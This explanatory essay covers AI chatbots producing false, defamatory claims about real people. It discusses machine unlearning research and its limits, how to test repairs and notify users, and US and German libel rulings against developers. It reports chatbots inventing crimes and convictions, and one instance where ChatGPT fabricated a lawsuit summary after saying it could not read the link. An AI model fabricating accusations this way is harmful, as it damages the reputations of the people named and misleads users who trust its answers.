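Forget(w) is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted material. Retain(w) is low when the model still does well on material the developer wants to keep. Distance(w, w₀) measures how far the weights have moved from their original values w₀, and the developer chooses a, b and c. The simplest Forget term is the usual training error with a minus sign, so training makes the model worse and worse at predicting the unwanted text. Because that error has no upper limit, training can reduce the total by making the model bad at everything if a is too large compared with b.

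Early unlearning benchmarks used material quite unlike a false accusation. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), MUSE used Harry Potter books and news articles, WMDP used hazardous scientific knowledge, and RWKU used facts about 200 famous people. Binns and Edwards expected that making a model forget an obscure person would take less work, because fewer documents mention them.

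Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, show how a test can make unlearning look better than it is. They trained models to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster, then asked about each fact in several ways. For example, a direct question was how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and a reversed one was which space shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. When training covered only direct questions, models unlearned with one method could still recall 16% of the facts when asked directly and 92% when asked in reverse. With another method, they could recall 4% and 100%. Accuracy on other questions about the same shuttle fell from 44% to between 0% and 16%.

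One method reacted to the word "Challenger" whenever it was capitalized, even in questions unrelated to the disaster. Something similar could happen with a person's name, and the developer would have accidentally built a name filter into the weights.

Better training examples greatly improved most of the methods. Peleg and colleagues used their own method to remove four topics in turn. Afterwards, the models gave only 3% of the facts in response to any of the standard questions, compared with 95% before. Accuracy on the most closely related questions fell only from 44.0% to 38.7%. Questions in French and Spanish, and attempts to trick the models, raised the share of facts recovered by no more than two percentage points for any of the main methods. These results are much better than the earlier ones, though the models were small and the topics few.

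In the same experiments, some methods suppressed the old answer without controlling what replaced it. When the topic to be forgotten was a living celebrity, these methods produced new and damaging false claims about her. Peleg and colleagues avoid this by training the model to say that it can't verify the information. That would stop the model from repeating the accusation against Berg, but a patient who asked would not learn that Berg is licensed.

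*ShadowBench* (2026) found that models which seemed to have forgotten a name still had many of the associations behind it. In one model, the overlap between its answers to direct questions and the original answers fell by almost two thirds, but accuracy on indirect associations fell only from 100% to 65%. Another model lost more of the associations, but its accuracy on questions about information it should have kept also fell by about half or more. O'Neill and colleagues saw a related effect with facts that later training had pushed out. Even when a model failed every question about a fact, it typically still assigned a plain statement of that fact a much higher probability than it had before learning it. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* notes in its review of earlier work that further training can also bring forgotten material back.

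For this reason, *Position* (2026) argues that "machine unlearning" should refer only to methods that match a model retrained without the data. Berg may not care about the terminology if the accusation has stopped appearing, but it matters if the developer promises her that the accusation is gone for good. Developers can't establish that by asking a test question and not getting the accusation in reply. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a January survey, concluded that most methods still trade off practicality, completeness and robustness.

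### When there is nothing to delete

When a model invents the claim about Berg, its training data may contain nothing like it. In the notation above, F is then empty, so D without F is D. A perfect unlearning method would return a model trained on the same data as the old one and just as likely to invent the claim. Xu and colleagues point out that, in general, a request to remove something from a model may not correspond to any identifiable set of training records.

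Berg could instead ask the developer to delete every document about her. This might help if the model stopped recognising her name and declined to answer, but it might also make things worse, because a model with fewer facts about a person has to guess more. The developer would have deleted true statements without knowing which outcome to expect.

The developer can still train the model to say that it knows of no action against Berg. This changes the output rather than the data. It may work well, but the developer has to test the model's answers to find out, since there is no record whose deletion would prove that the training worked.

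A new training run gives the developer its best chance to address the causes of false output. It can leave out pages it knows to be false, include the corrected versions, and reward the model for admitting ignorance. Binns and Edwards describe a way to make later deletions take less computation. The developer trains the model in segments and saves the weights along the way, so that it can go back and redo only the affected segment. This method doesn't help with a fabrication either.

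A new model can also have new problems. News reports about a chatbot's false accusation repeat the person's name next to the alleged crime. The next model may train on those reports, and it might not learn from them that the accusation was false. A developer that trains a new model from scratch loses any edits made to the old model's weights, but can keep using a list of stored corrections if someone connects it to the new product.

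### How many times to ask

Checking whether a repair has worked is harder in a language model than in a database. Binns and Edwards explain that someone can try every possible query in a simple lookup table, but people can ask a chatbot anything, and it generates its words partly at random. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises unlearning research for mostly looking at the single answer a model gives with this randomness switched off. Information missing from that answer may still appear if somebody asks repeatedly.

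Suppose that a false statement appears in a share q of answers. One trial misses it with probability 1 − q, so n independent trials all miss it with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

If the error appears in 1% of answers (q = 1%), a tester who runs 100 trials has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99^100). The tester needs about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Rarer errors require many more trials. If a repair has reduced q from 5% to 0.5%, a tester who runs 300 trials still has a 22% chance of missing the error. Finding no errors in 300 trials therefore suggests that q is probably below 1%, but not that it is zero. At an error rate of 1%, someone whose name comes up in 10,000 answers a month would be the subject of about 100 false answers.

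The trials have to be independent, so each needs a new conversation, because a chatbot that has just answered correctly will tend to stay consistent with that answer. They should also use the settings that customers get. The developer should run the same test before the repair, since otherwise it can't tell whether the repair worked or the error was already rare.

Testing one wording of a question tells a developer little about how the model answers others. For Berg, a tester could write 10 versions of the question, including reversed ones ("Which dentists in this town have lost their licence?") and ones that leave out her name. Running each version in five languages, with and without web search, makes 100 combinations. Three trials of each would produce 300 answers and a fair idea of the overall error rate. But if an error appears in 10% of answers to just one combination, all three trials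 of that combination would miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). The developer can run more trials under the conditions that led to the original complaint, and could have another model read the answers while staff check a sample.

Half the test should check whether the repair damaged other answers. The chatbot should still give Berg's opening hours, and it should still report that another dentist with a similar name really did lose his licence. If the repaired model's answers describe every dentist as licensed, it will pass every test about Berg's licence, but patients won't get the warning they need about the other dentist.

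The developer should add the finished set of questions to the tests it runs before releasing any new model, along with the tests from other confirmed complaints. A new model may repeat an error that was corrected in an earlier one, when no one at the company remembers the Berg case. Automating the tests costs little compared with training the model, and it would let the developer find the error before a patient does.

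### Telling people who saw the false answer

When a newspaper corrects a false story, it prints the correction in a later issue and often adds a note to the online article. Many of the original readers miss the correction, but subscribers have some chance of seeing it, and anyone who finds the article later will see the note. Berg's patients read the claim in separate private conversations. If the developer repairs the model, new users get the right answer, but earlier users receive no correction.

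A developer that searched its chat logs for the false claim and attached a correction to each conversation would miss people who had deleted the conversation or used the chatbot without an account. It would usually miss customers of other companies' products too, because only those companies know who the users are. It also couldn't reach someone who had only heard about the answer from a friend.

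To notify users of a correction six months later, the developer has to keep everyone's conversations for six months, including the vast majority that will never need a correction. This poses a considerable privacy risk, because those conversations may contain medical or legal problems and a hacker or a court could obtain them. Keeping only a short record of each answer that accuses a named person would take less storage, but it would create a list of who had asked about whose alleged crimes, which many users would consider more sensitive than an ordinary chat log.

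The developer could instead check a conversation only when its user opens it again. The app would compare the old answers with the list of stored corrections and display a note beside any that matched. Staff wouldn't need to read anything, and the developer wouldn't have to keep logs longer than users chose to. People who never reopened the conversation would miss the correction, much as some newspaper readers miss printed ones. The same check could remove the false claim from an assistant's long-term memory, where it might otherwise influence later answers without the user noticing.

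Notices make most sense for falsehoods that are serious, recent and confirmed. Even then, a notice about Berg's licence might remind patients of a claim they had forgotten or never believed, so the developer should ask her before sending any. If she is about to sell her practice, she may want every reader to get the correction, while another dentist might prefer that no notices be sent.

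## Liability in the United States and the effect of a warning letter

By June 2026, Eugene Volokh had counted nine American lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Reason, 2026). Three have produced rulings that discuss libel law, but the rulings came at different stages of litigation, so they differ in how much they decide.

A defendant can first try to end a lawsuit with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid claim. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath in a process called discovery. The defendant can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling in its favor without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

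| Case | Statements complained of | Earlier warnings | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | One false summary of a lawsuit, shown to one journalist | None | OpenAI won on summary judgment in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | 22 outputs from August to October 2025 | Public posts in 2023 and 2024, and two letters in summer 2025 | The judge refused to dismiss the case in July 2026 |
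| *Keene v. Google* (federal court in Illinois) | Four AI Overviews from May and June 2025, with later ones added in October 2026 | Three complaints in 2025, according to Keene | The judge let the claims over three of the four go forward in September 2026 |

A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can still lose. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let Mark Walters's case continue without giving any reasons, and 16 months later the same court ruled against him.

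Other disputes ended before a judge ruled on libel. A federal court in Maryland sent Jeffery Battle's claim against Microsoft to private arbitration in 2024, so the court did not decide whether merging two men's records is defamatory. Robert Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta ended in a settlement in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*, Meta hired him to advise it on political bias in its chatbot, and the other terms are secret. The article also reports that no American court had yet awarded damages over a chatbot's output.

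### Whether Section 230 protects the developer

If Section 230 covered AI output, most of these lawsuits would fail at the start. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't, because nobody else provided the output. Jess Miers argued on Techdirt in 2023 that it does, because a chatbot's output depends on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote. But a newspaper article also depends on questions and sources, and the newspaper is still responsible for what it prints.

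Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argued more cautiously that AI systems should have no blanket immunity, but that immunity in a particular case would depend on how the system works. To decide whether a website helped create unlawful content, courts often ask whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. If a chatbot quotes the blog about Maria Lind word for word and links to it, the developer can say that it added nothing, much like a search engine showing an extract. If the chatbot invents her conviction, nobody else supplied that claim. An accurate paraphrase of the blog falls between the two, and a court could decide it either way.

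In the eighth and ninth lawsuits on Volokh's list, Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and xAI because their chatbots allegedly wrote that court rulings had held him responsible for fraud or deception. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had sold them without the required registration, but it made no finding of fraud, and he settled without admitting any. Both lawsuits are awkward because the source is real and any exaggeration came from the chatbots. As Reason points out, people often bring this kind of complaint against newspapers. Section 230 would probably not cover the exaggerated part. Grybniak could still lose, because American law allows small inaccuracies when the gist of a statement is true, and the settlement included orders under provisions on misleading investors.

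No American ruling has settled the point. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams lists the three arguments Google made for dismissal, and Section 230 isn't one of them. For that motion, Google also assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether it can.

### Who read the false statement

A statement counts as published if even one person other than the plaintiff reads it. The statement about Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, had one such reader, the journalist Frederick Riehl. In May 2023, Riehl was researching a lawsuit that a gun rights foundation had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint and asked for another summary. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after he had tried several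 times, it produced a summary that falsely described the lawsuit as accusing Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was untrue.

Starbuck has to show that people saw 22 outputs, and he doesn't yet have a named witness for any of them. He alleges that his children and colleagues received false statements, and that two people approached him in 2025 about things they had read in a Google AI tool's output. His lawyer conceded in court that these two would eventually have to be named and questioned, and that this was "probably our problem at that stage".

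Starbuck claims that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the chatbot itself. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system that he accused of constantly making things up. Adams replied that she couldn't assume, at this stage, that the system's output was always false. The chatbot might have tracked its users and counted correctly, she reasoned, and Delaware requires only that a complaint's allegations be possible. She may be right procedurally, but the number is worthless as an estimate of the audience, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations and a seven-digit total is the sort of detail that language models invent. Volokh wrote on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) that he didn't consider an AI's statements about the facts to be admissions by its developer, or even evidence.

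The developer's logs, if the company still had them, could supply better evidence by showing how many users had asked about Starbuck and what answers they received. Someone who writes to a developer about a false answer therefore has good reason to ask it to preserve the relevant records. The logs could also hurt the complainant's case, because they may show that nearly all the false answers went to the complainant or to friends checking whether the error was still there. Volokh doubts that output shown to people who already knew about the falsehoods can support a claim.

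Keene's evidence on this point is more conventional. He says that family members, friends and acquaintances saw two of the four AI Overviews. According to Bot Mutiny, his amended complaint lists by name people who allegedly saw the same or similar results.

### Disclaimers and the reasonable reader

A statement is libel only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. OpenAI's warnings helped it win on this point, but Google's have not helped it so far.

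When Riehl used ChatGPT, a line below the text box warned that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", according to a court filing by OpenAI. In its terms of use, OpenAI told users to verify output before publishing it. Riehl had already seen ChatGPT produce what he called "flat-out fictional responses". Judge Tracie Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in his position could not have taken the summary as fact. She also relied on Riehl's admission that he knew it was false. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) also attributed the result partly to Walters's failure to show that Riehl believed the output.

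How much of this would help a developer in another case depends on which warning was decisive. The general notice went to every user, but ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it couldn't read the document and that its information ended before the lawsuit began. A commentary published by AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Cason on both of these specific warnings. Compared with the general notice, they are much stronger evidence that Riehl had no reason to believe the answer. A patient who asks whether Hanna Berg still has her licence would get no such specific warning. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) includes the significance of disclaimers among the questions the judgment raises.

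Google made a broader argument in Keene's case in January 2026, telling the court that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of the disclaimers that came with them (Mealey's *Google* (2026) reported the brief). Judge Thomas Durkin rejected this argument for now on 14 September 2026. Keene's lawyer had run test searches and found no disclaimer, so whether one appeared was a disputed fact to be resolved later. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

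Durkin also found *Walters* unpersuasive because Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen repeated signs that its answer was unreliable, whereas somebody who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into Google is looking for a fact and gets the AI's answer without asking for it. Google argued that readers could click on the linked Wikipedia article and see that it didn't say Keene was serving a life sentence. Durkin thought many users would have no reason to click, and that the citation made the false statement look better supported. He also quoted Google's description of its search engine as meant to connect people to "relevant and reliable information". Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that a Munich court rejected a similar defence.

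Durkin has the better argument about search results. After *Milkovich*, the words "in my opinion" don't protect an accusation, and a disclaimer that the text above may contain mistakes seems no more effective. A newspaper that printed such a disclaimer on every page would still be liable for its libels. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this whole type of lawsuit is moot, since every developer can add one.

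Under libel law, whether a sentence is defamatory depends on what a reasonable reader would understand it to mean. If a printing error turns "witness" into "suspect", the newspaper has published a defamatory sentence that nobody meant to write. Some sceptics doubt that AI output is a statement at all, because a language model believes nothing and nobody at the company chose the words. The absence of a human author matters a great deal to whether the company was at fault, but it doesn't prevent the output from being a statement.

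### What a plaintiff has to have lost

OpenAI won on a third, separate ground because Walters testified that the false summary had not harmed him and that he wanted no compensation. He argued that the court should presume damage because the summary accused him of a crime, but Cason held that his admission rebutted any presumption.

Walters also couldn't recover punitive damages, partly because he had never asked OpenAI to correct or retract the statement. Georgia law requires such a request first, regardless of what the defendant knew. Many other states also have retraction laws, but their requirements differ, and legislators mostly wrote them with newspapers and broadcasters in mind.

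Starbuck's claim survived on this element because he described specific fears for his family's safety and mentioned death threats. Google argued that courts can't presume damage under the law of Tennessee, where he lives. Adams found that emotional distress would be enough under Tennessee law too, so she didn't have to choose between the two states' laws.

A business may find it easier to show a loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google, alleging that AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says customers cancelled contracts as a result. A cancelled contract has a price, and a customer can testify about why they cancelled. The amount Keene is demanding is less clear. According to Bot Mutiny, he asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of his amended complaint, but a later paragraph gives a figure that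 appears to mean $250 million.

### Fault when nobody has complained

A developer usually doesn't know that its system has given a particular answer until someone complains about it. Until then, actual malice is nearly impossible to prove. In *Walters*, the judge found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that Riehl would get a false summary. Henderson and colleagues had expected fault to be a serious obstacle for plaintiffs, because fault depends on what a person knew or intended, and a machine produces the output.

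Private figures need to prove only negligence, and Cason considered that standard too, although she classed Walters as a public figure on gun rights. She found that he had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing false output, and Walters didn't challenge this.

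Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would sometimes produce falsehoods. Cason rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability, making a developer liable for every mistaken output "no matter the care it took". Her objection is sound, since newspapers also know that they will print some errors, and people don't consider them negligent merely for publishing.

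Developers may still be found negligent. Goldman observes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller developers may not. Walters lost partly because he brought no expert of his own, and a better-prepared plaintiff could point to a specific precaution that the developer didn't take.

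In 2023, Volokh proposed allowing negligent design claims against AI developers over defamatory output. A private person who had suffered a real loss could argue, for instance, that the developer should have checked whether the quotations in its system's answers existed anywhere before showing them to users. Such a claim doesn't require a warning letter, because the alleged fault is in how the company built the system.

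Critics worry that the threat of such claims would lead developers to block too much. American negligence law has a well-known formula for this sort of trade-off, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is one that a reasonable person would take if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Courts in libel cases more often compare a publisher with its profession, as Cason did, but the formula shows what the two camps disagree about.

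Suppose that one in 10,000 answers accusing a named person of something causes a libel worth $500 in harm, and that a check would prevent all of these. P × L is then 5 cents per answer. If running the check costs a tenth of a cent, leaving it out looks negligent. But suppose the check also withholds 5% of true accusations, each worth $2 to the people who would have read it. This adds about 10 cents to the burden, and leaving out the check becomes reasonable. If the developer can reduce that share to 1%, the added burden falls to about 2 cents, and leaving out the check is negligent again. These numbers are invented, but they show that a developer's duty could grow as its checks become more accurate, and that a court would demand too many precautions if it ignored the loss from withholding true answers.

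### Starbuck's warnings to Google

In December 2023, Starbuck discovered that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X on 13 December, tagged the company and its chief executive, and asked for a retraction and correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they continued the conversation by email. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help him without success and had handed in her resignation. By then Google had combined Bard with Gemini.

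Starbuck sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and Google's legal department received both. The 22 outputs he is suing over date from 14 August to 17 October, and five of them appeared on 14 August, two days after the second letter. In the opinion, Bard's statements are background, and Starbuck uses them as evidence of what Google knew. Some news reports, including one by Claims Journal (2026), described the lawsuit as being about those statements.

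Because Starbuck is a public figure, he has to prove that somebody responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and he can't attribute that malice to the company as a whole. Google argued that letters to its lawyers didn't prove actual malice by the people who run its AI, and that Starbuck hadn't revealed what the letters contained.

Adams had not seen the letters either. She reasoned that they might have identified the same 22 false statements and reached the people responsible for policing the output, who might then have done nothing although they could have acted. If Starbuck can prove all of this, it would be evidence of actual malice. She cited earlier decisions in which a refusal to retract a known error supported such a finding. She also saw no reason to assume that Google's legal department plays no part in policing what its AI tools produce, since running them is a team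 effort.

Her ruling decides very little about what a letter proves. Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, a lower bar than the plausibility that federal courts require, and Volokh and Bambauer call the state's pleading rules unusually permissive. The first of her three possibilities is also less simple than it sounds, because letters from July and August can't have quoted outputs that the system produced afterwards. They could have covered the same accusations only if Google's AI had already been producing them.

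Adams also relied on a weaker allegation, Starbuck's claim that the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. She called the theory sensational but declined to disregard it before discovery. Volokh considers such alleged admissions a red herring, but he took the letters seriously. He wrote that if Google's lawyers and executives knew of the false statements and the company continued to publish them, that might be enough to show actual malice.

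He has held this view since 2023, when he argued that a developer should be open to liability for repeating a specific false statement if it has learned of the statement and does nothing reasonable to block it. The rule fits AI output better than a printed article. A complaint about a newspaper story normally arrives after publication, so it can't change what the editor knew when the story ran. American courts also generally treat a web page that stays online as a single publication, however many people read it later. A chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so there is a strong argument that each answer it gives after the warning is a new publication.

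### The next false statement in different words

A warning letter can quote only what the system has already written, but the system may give the next user a different sentence. The hardest legal question in these cases is whether the letter also gives the developer knowledge of that new sentence. Neither Adams nor Durkin had to answer it.

Suppose Berg writes to a developer that its chatbot has falsely told a patient she has lost her licence, and encloses her entry in the regulator's register, which shows an active licence and no disciplinary history. Over the next month, the chatbot tells other users three things, all false:

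- "Berg is no longer allowed to practise."
- "The regulator suspended Berg in 2021."
- "A patient sued Berg over a botched extraction."

Actual malice concerns whether somebody knew that a statement was false, so the knowledge should extend to every sentence that asserts the same fact, however it is worded. Anyone who has read Berg's letter and checked the register of licences knows that the first sentence is false. They also know that the second is false, because the register would show a suspension. They don't know whether the third is false, because Berg never mentioned a lawsuit and the register doesn't list lawsuits.

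Keene's allegations cover the same range. He complained three times in 2025, twice in May and once after 27 June, and says that Google apologised each time. According to the amended complaint, an AI Overview still falsely stated in June 2026 that he was serving a life sentence. If the complaint is accurate, Google had been told about this error a year earlier and will struggle to argue that nobody there knew the statement was false. Keene also objects to newer statements that called him a gun dealer or a drug "kingpin". Google could not learn whether he ever sold guns from a letter explaining that he is not in prison for life. The drug claim is even harder to judge, because he pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs, though the conviction was later expunged. Durkin allowed the claims over all the AI Overviews to proceed except one, which was about a drug trafficking conviction.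 Bot Mutiny reported in mid-October that Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint.

Google could reply that knowing an accusation is false does not mean knowing that its system will repeat it. An editor who prints a falsehood has read it first, but nobody at a developer reads an answer before the user does. A plaintiff would therefore probably need to show both that staff knew the accusation was false and that they knew the system was likely to make it again. A well-documented letter can establish the first, and the developer's own tests can establish the second. If staff found the accusation in 30 of 300 trials after a repair, they knew that about one relevant answer in ten would repeat it. If they found none, and the accusation came back months later in an unusual form, they could honestly say that they thought they had fixed it.

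This gives a careless developer a reason not to run the tests, and the law only partly counters it. Failing to investigate is not reckless by itself, but in 1989 the Supreme Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice. A company that stopped testing names after complaints in order to stay ignorant would be at serious risk if a plaintiff found an email showing that motive.

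The problem is harder with Starbuck's list. One accusation, that he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot, appears four times, so a letter sent after the first could have given Google knowledge of the other three. But most of the rest differ from one another, and no letter could have named each one in advance. His best argument is that, after enough warnings, people at Google knew their system regularly invented crimes about him.

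That kind of knowledge falls between two that courts have dealt with: knowing that a system sometimes errs, which was not enough in *Walters*, and knowing that a specific sentence is false, which clearly would be. Whether knowledge about one person is enough should depend on how often the system's accusations against that person turn out to be false. Suppose a developer tests questions about a complainant and collects 40 accusations. If 38 are false, staff have good reason to expect the next one to be false too, which looks very much like a "high degree of awareness" of probable falsity. If only two are false, they have reason to expect the next one to be true. Starbuck's 22 outputs don't show how often the accusations against him were false, because a plaintiff naturally lists only the statements he says are false.

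There is a strong objection to letting knowledge about a person count toward liability. A developer can't write a rule that blocks every accusation a model might invent, so the only sure way to avoid liability would be to stop answering about that person at all. OpenAI's filter on Brian Hood's name is an example. A politician could use the same threat to get a chatbot to drop a true story, since one fabrication would be enough to make the company nervous about everything else the chatbot said about him. Volokh's rule is safer in this respect, because it covers only the specific statement in the notice. But such a narrow rule would have given Starbuck little protection if, as he alleges, each false accusation was followed by a different one.

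A court could reduce the conflict by looking at what the developer did after the warning. Google complained that Starbuck never explained how it could have fixed the problem, and Adams replied that Starbuck didn't have to at this stage. Starbuck will probably have to address it at trial, since it is difficult to call a company reckless for failing to do the impossible. Developers do have some measures available, though they are imperfect. For example, a developer can require a source before its system outputs an accusation of crime against a repeat complainant, which would still allow accusations supported by a court report or a newspaper investigation. A developer that did this promptly and tested the result would have a good defence against a charge of recklessness, even if another false sentence got past the check. Under *Walters*, evidence of serious efforts to reduce errors counts in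 the developer's favour. However, OpenAI had received no warning in that case, and a company that has received several should expect a stricter court.

### From a request to evidence

Under Section 230, Lind's letter asking an American review site to delete a post is only a request, even if she attaches conclusive proof. If she sends the same proof to a developer whose model has invented a criminal conviction for her, and Section 230 doesn't apply, a jury could later use the letter to decide what the company knew and when.

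If Lind's letter may serve as evidence and not only as a request, she should be able to prove the date it arrived. She should describe the false fact as well as quote the sentence, so that the letter clearly covers reworded versions. She should also send it through the developer's complaint form and to its legal department, since Google's defence relied partly on who had received Starbuck's letters. In Georgia, she would also need to ask for a correction or retraction to keep the possibility of punitive damages.

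The proof in a warning letter matters more than its tone. American courts have long accepted that publishers don't have to believe a denial, because guilty people issue denials too. A newspaper with a good source can publish over the subject's protests. A developer whose system repeated a newspaper report is in much the same position, so a letter that says only "this is false" changes little. But if the system fabricated the statement, staff who have searched and found no source have no evidence to weigh against Lind's denial, and can then hardly claim to believe the accusation.

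A letter about a true statement creates no liability, but the developer's lawyers may not know whether the statement is true. A threatening letter then leaves the developer, like the blogger, with a small risk of an expensive lawsuit, while removing the statement costs almost nothing. In the United States, neither the author of the original report nor the people who would have read about it have any obvious claim against a developer whose chatbot stops mentioning it.

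## Liability and correction rights outside the United States

On 20 January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's online shop and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The overview falsely stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, and it linked the publisher and a subsidiary to two unrelated companies. Six days later, another search produced similar accusations in different words. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and didn't mention the publishers.

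On 2 February, the publishers' lawyers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, with a copy by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. According to the publishers, a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

The publishers applied for an interim injunction (a provisional court order), and the Munich Regional Court granted most of it on 28 May. The court treated the overviews as Google's own content (LG München I, 2026).

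### Direct and indirect liability

In Germany, someone whose reputation suffers from a false statement can demand that whoever is responsible stop making it, even if nobody was at fault. Someone who causes the harm, such as a blogger who writes a false story, is directly liable. A host or search engine that contributes to harm somebody else causes is indirectly liable, but only if it had a duty to check the statement and failed to do so.

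TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains when search engines have this duty. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that a search engine must act on a link only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. It reasoned that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages it finds, and that people couldn't use the web without search engines. The court had ruled similarly on autocomplete in 2013. It considered the suggestions Google's own, but still held Google liable only once Google knew of a violation.

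Google wanted the same protection for AI Overviews. LG München I refused, for several reasons:

- Google's system had written a new text, with a "yes", a list of the supposed scam's features and advice on what to do. None of the cited pages had this structure.
- Some of the accusations appeared on none of those pages.
- Google could check an overview by comparing it with its sources, without contacting their authors.
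- People can use a search engine without AI Overviews.
- The publishers couldn't sue the cited websites, because those sites had never made the accusation.

The last reason is the most persuasive. If Google only had to act on obvious violations, a person would have no remedy against a fabricated statement that took some research to disprove. The argument is weaker for relayed statements, because Lind can seek a remedy from the blogger.

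Under direct liability, a claimant normally doesn't have to warn Google first, and the court denied Google the protection that the Digital Services Act gives to hosts. But the court also wrote that one might consider requiring a check only after a complaint, and that this made no difference here because Google had received complaints by email and through the form. TCI Law reads the judgment as a rejection of the notice procedure for AI Overviews. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the law firm Grünecker, puts more weight on the duty to check after a complaint and suggests that this duty may matter more in practice. A German court could still rule either way if a claimant sued without complaining first.

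Under German law, a court can grant an injunction against a developer that was not at fault, but a claim for damages under the same part of the civil code requires intent or negligence. A developer with no reason to expect a false statement may therefore have to stop making it but not have to pay for lost sales.

### What the Munich injunction covers

The court prohibited eight claims about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary, as they had appeared in the overviews. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. German courts usually extend such an order to later statements that are the same in substance, so this one would probably cover a paraphrase of a prohibited claim, but a new accusation would need a new order. The court also refused to limit the injunction to Germany, because other EU countries recognise its judgments.

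By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed to tell users not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, which is close to the correction the publishers needed. Google argued that this change made an injunction unnecessary. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed a promise to pay a penalty if it repeated the statements, and could not rule out that its system would produce them again. A developer in Google's position presumably could not avoid an injunction by showing that an accusation was absent from 300 test answers.

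The burden of proof also helped the publishers. In Germany, someone who makes a seriously damaging factual claim generally has to prove it true, whereas an American plaintiff usually has to prove it false. Google submitted online reviews in which customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service. The court held that reviews by unknown users didn't prove the complaints, and that Google had adopted the complaints by basing its own statements on them. The injunction therefore covers some unverified claims as well as the invented connection to other companies. If a chatbot told German users as fact that Lind kept her staff's tips, its developer would probably have to prove it.

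The court classed the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. It still prohibited the opinion, mainly because the accusation rested on the false connection. The court also gave the opinion less weight because an algorithm had generated it, so it didn't express anyone's conviction and was mostly part of Google's business. A human reviewer who wrote the same words might therefore have had a better defence.

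The publishers lost on two points. First, they had not shown that they didn't work with a debt collection company, and the court didn't consider the claim damaging enough to make Google prove it was true. Second, another statement they objected to did not appear in either overview. At most, readers might have inferred it, and the court would not grant a prohibition on that basis.

Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No appeal decision had been reported by early December. The injunction is provisional, and full proceedings could still follow.

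### How other German courts have ruled

The Aachen Regional Court followed Munich in September 2026, in the case of the doctor to whom Google's AI Mode attributed another man's conviction. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), a colleague told the doctor about the answer on 28 August. He wrote to Google the same day to explain the mistake, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter on 15 September also achieved nothing. The court issued its order on 24 September, 27 days after the doctor learned of the answer.

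The Aachen court relied on Google's knowledge as well as its control of the system, so it didn't have to decide whether Google would have been liable without a complaint. It also wrote that Google could easily have checked the statements, because its own AI would have identified them as false if given the doctor's objections. This is a poor check for a developer to rely on, because a chatbot may agree with an objection that is wrong, and a minister could exploit that to get a true report removed. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is better.

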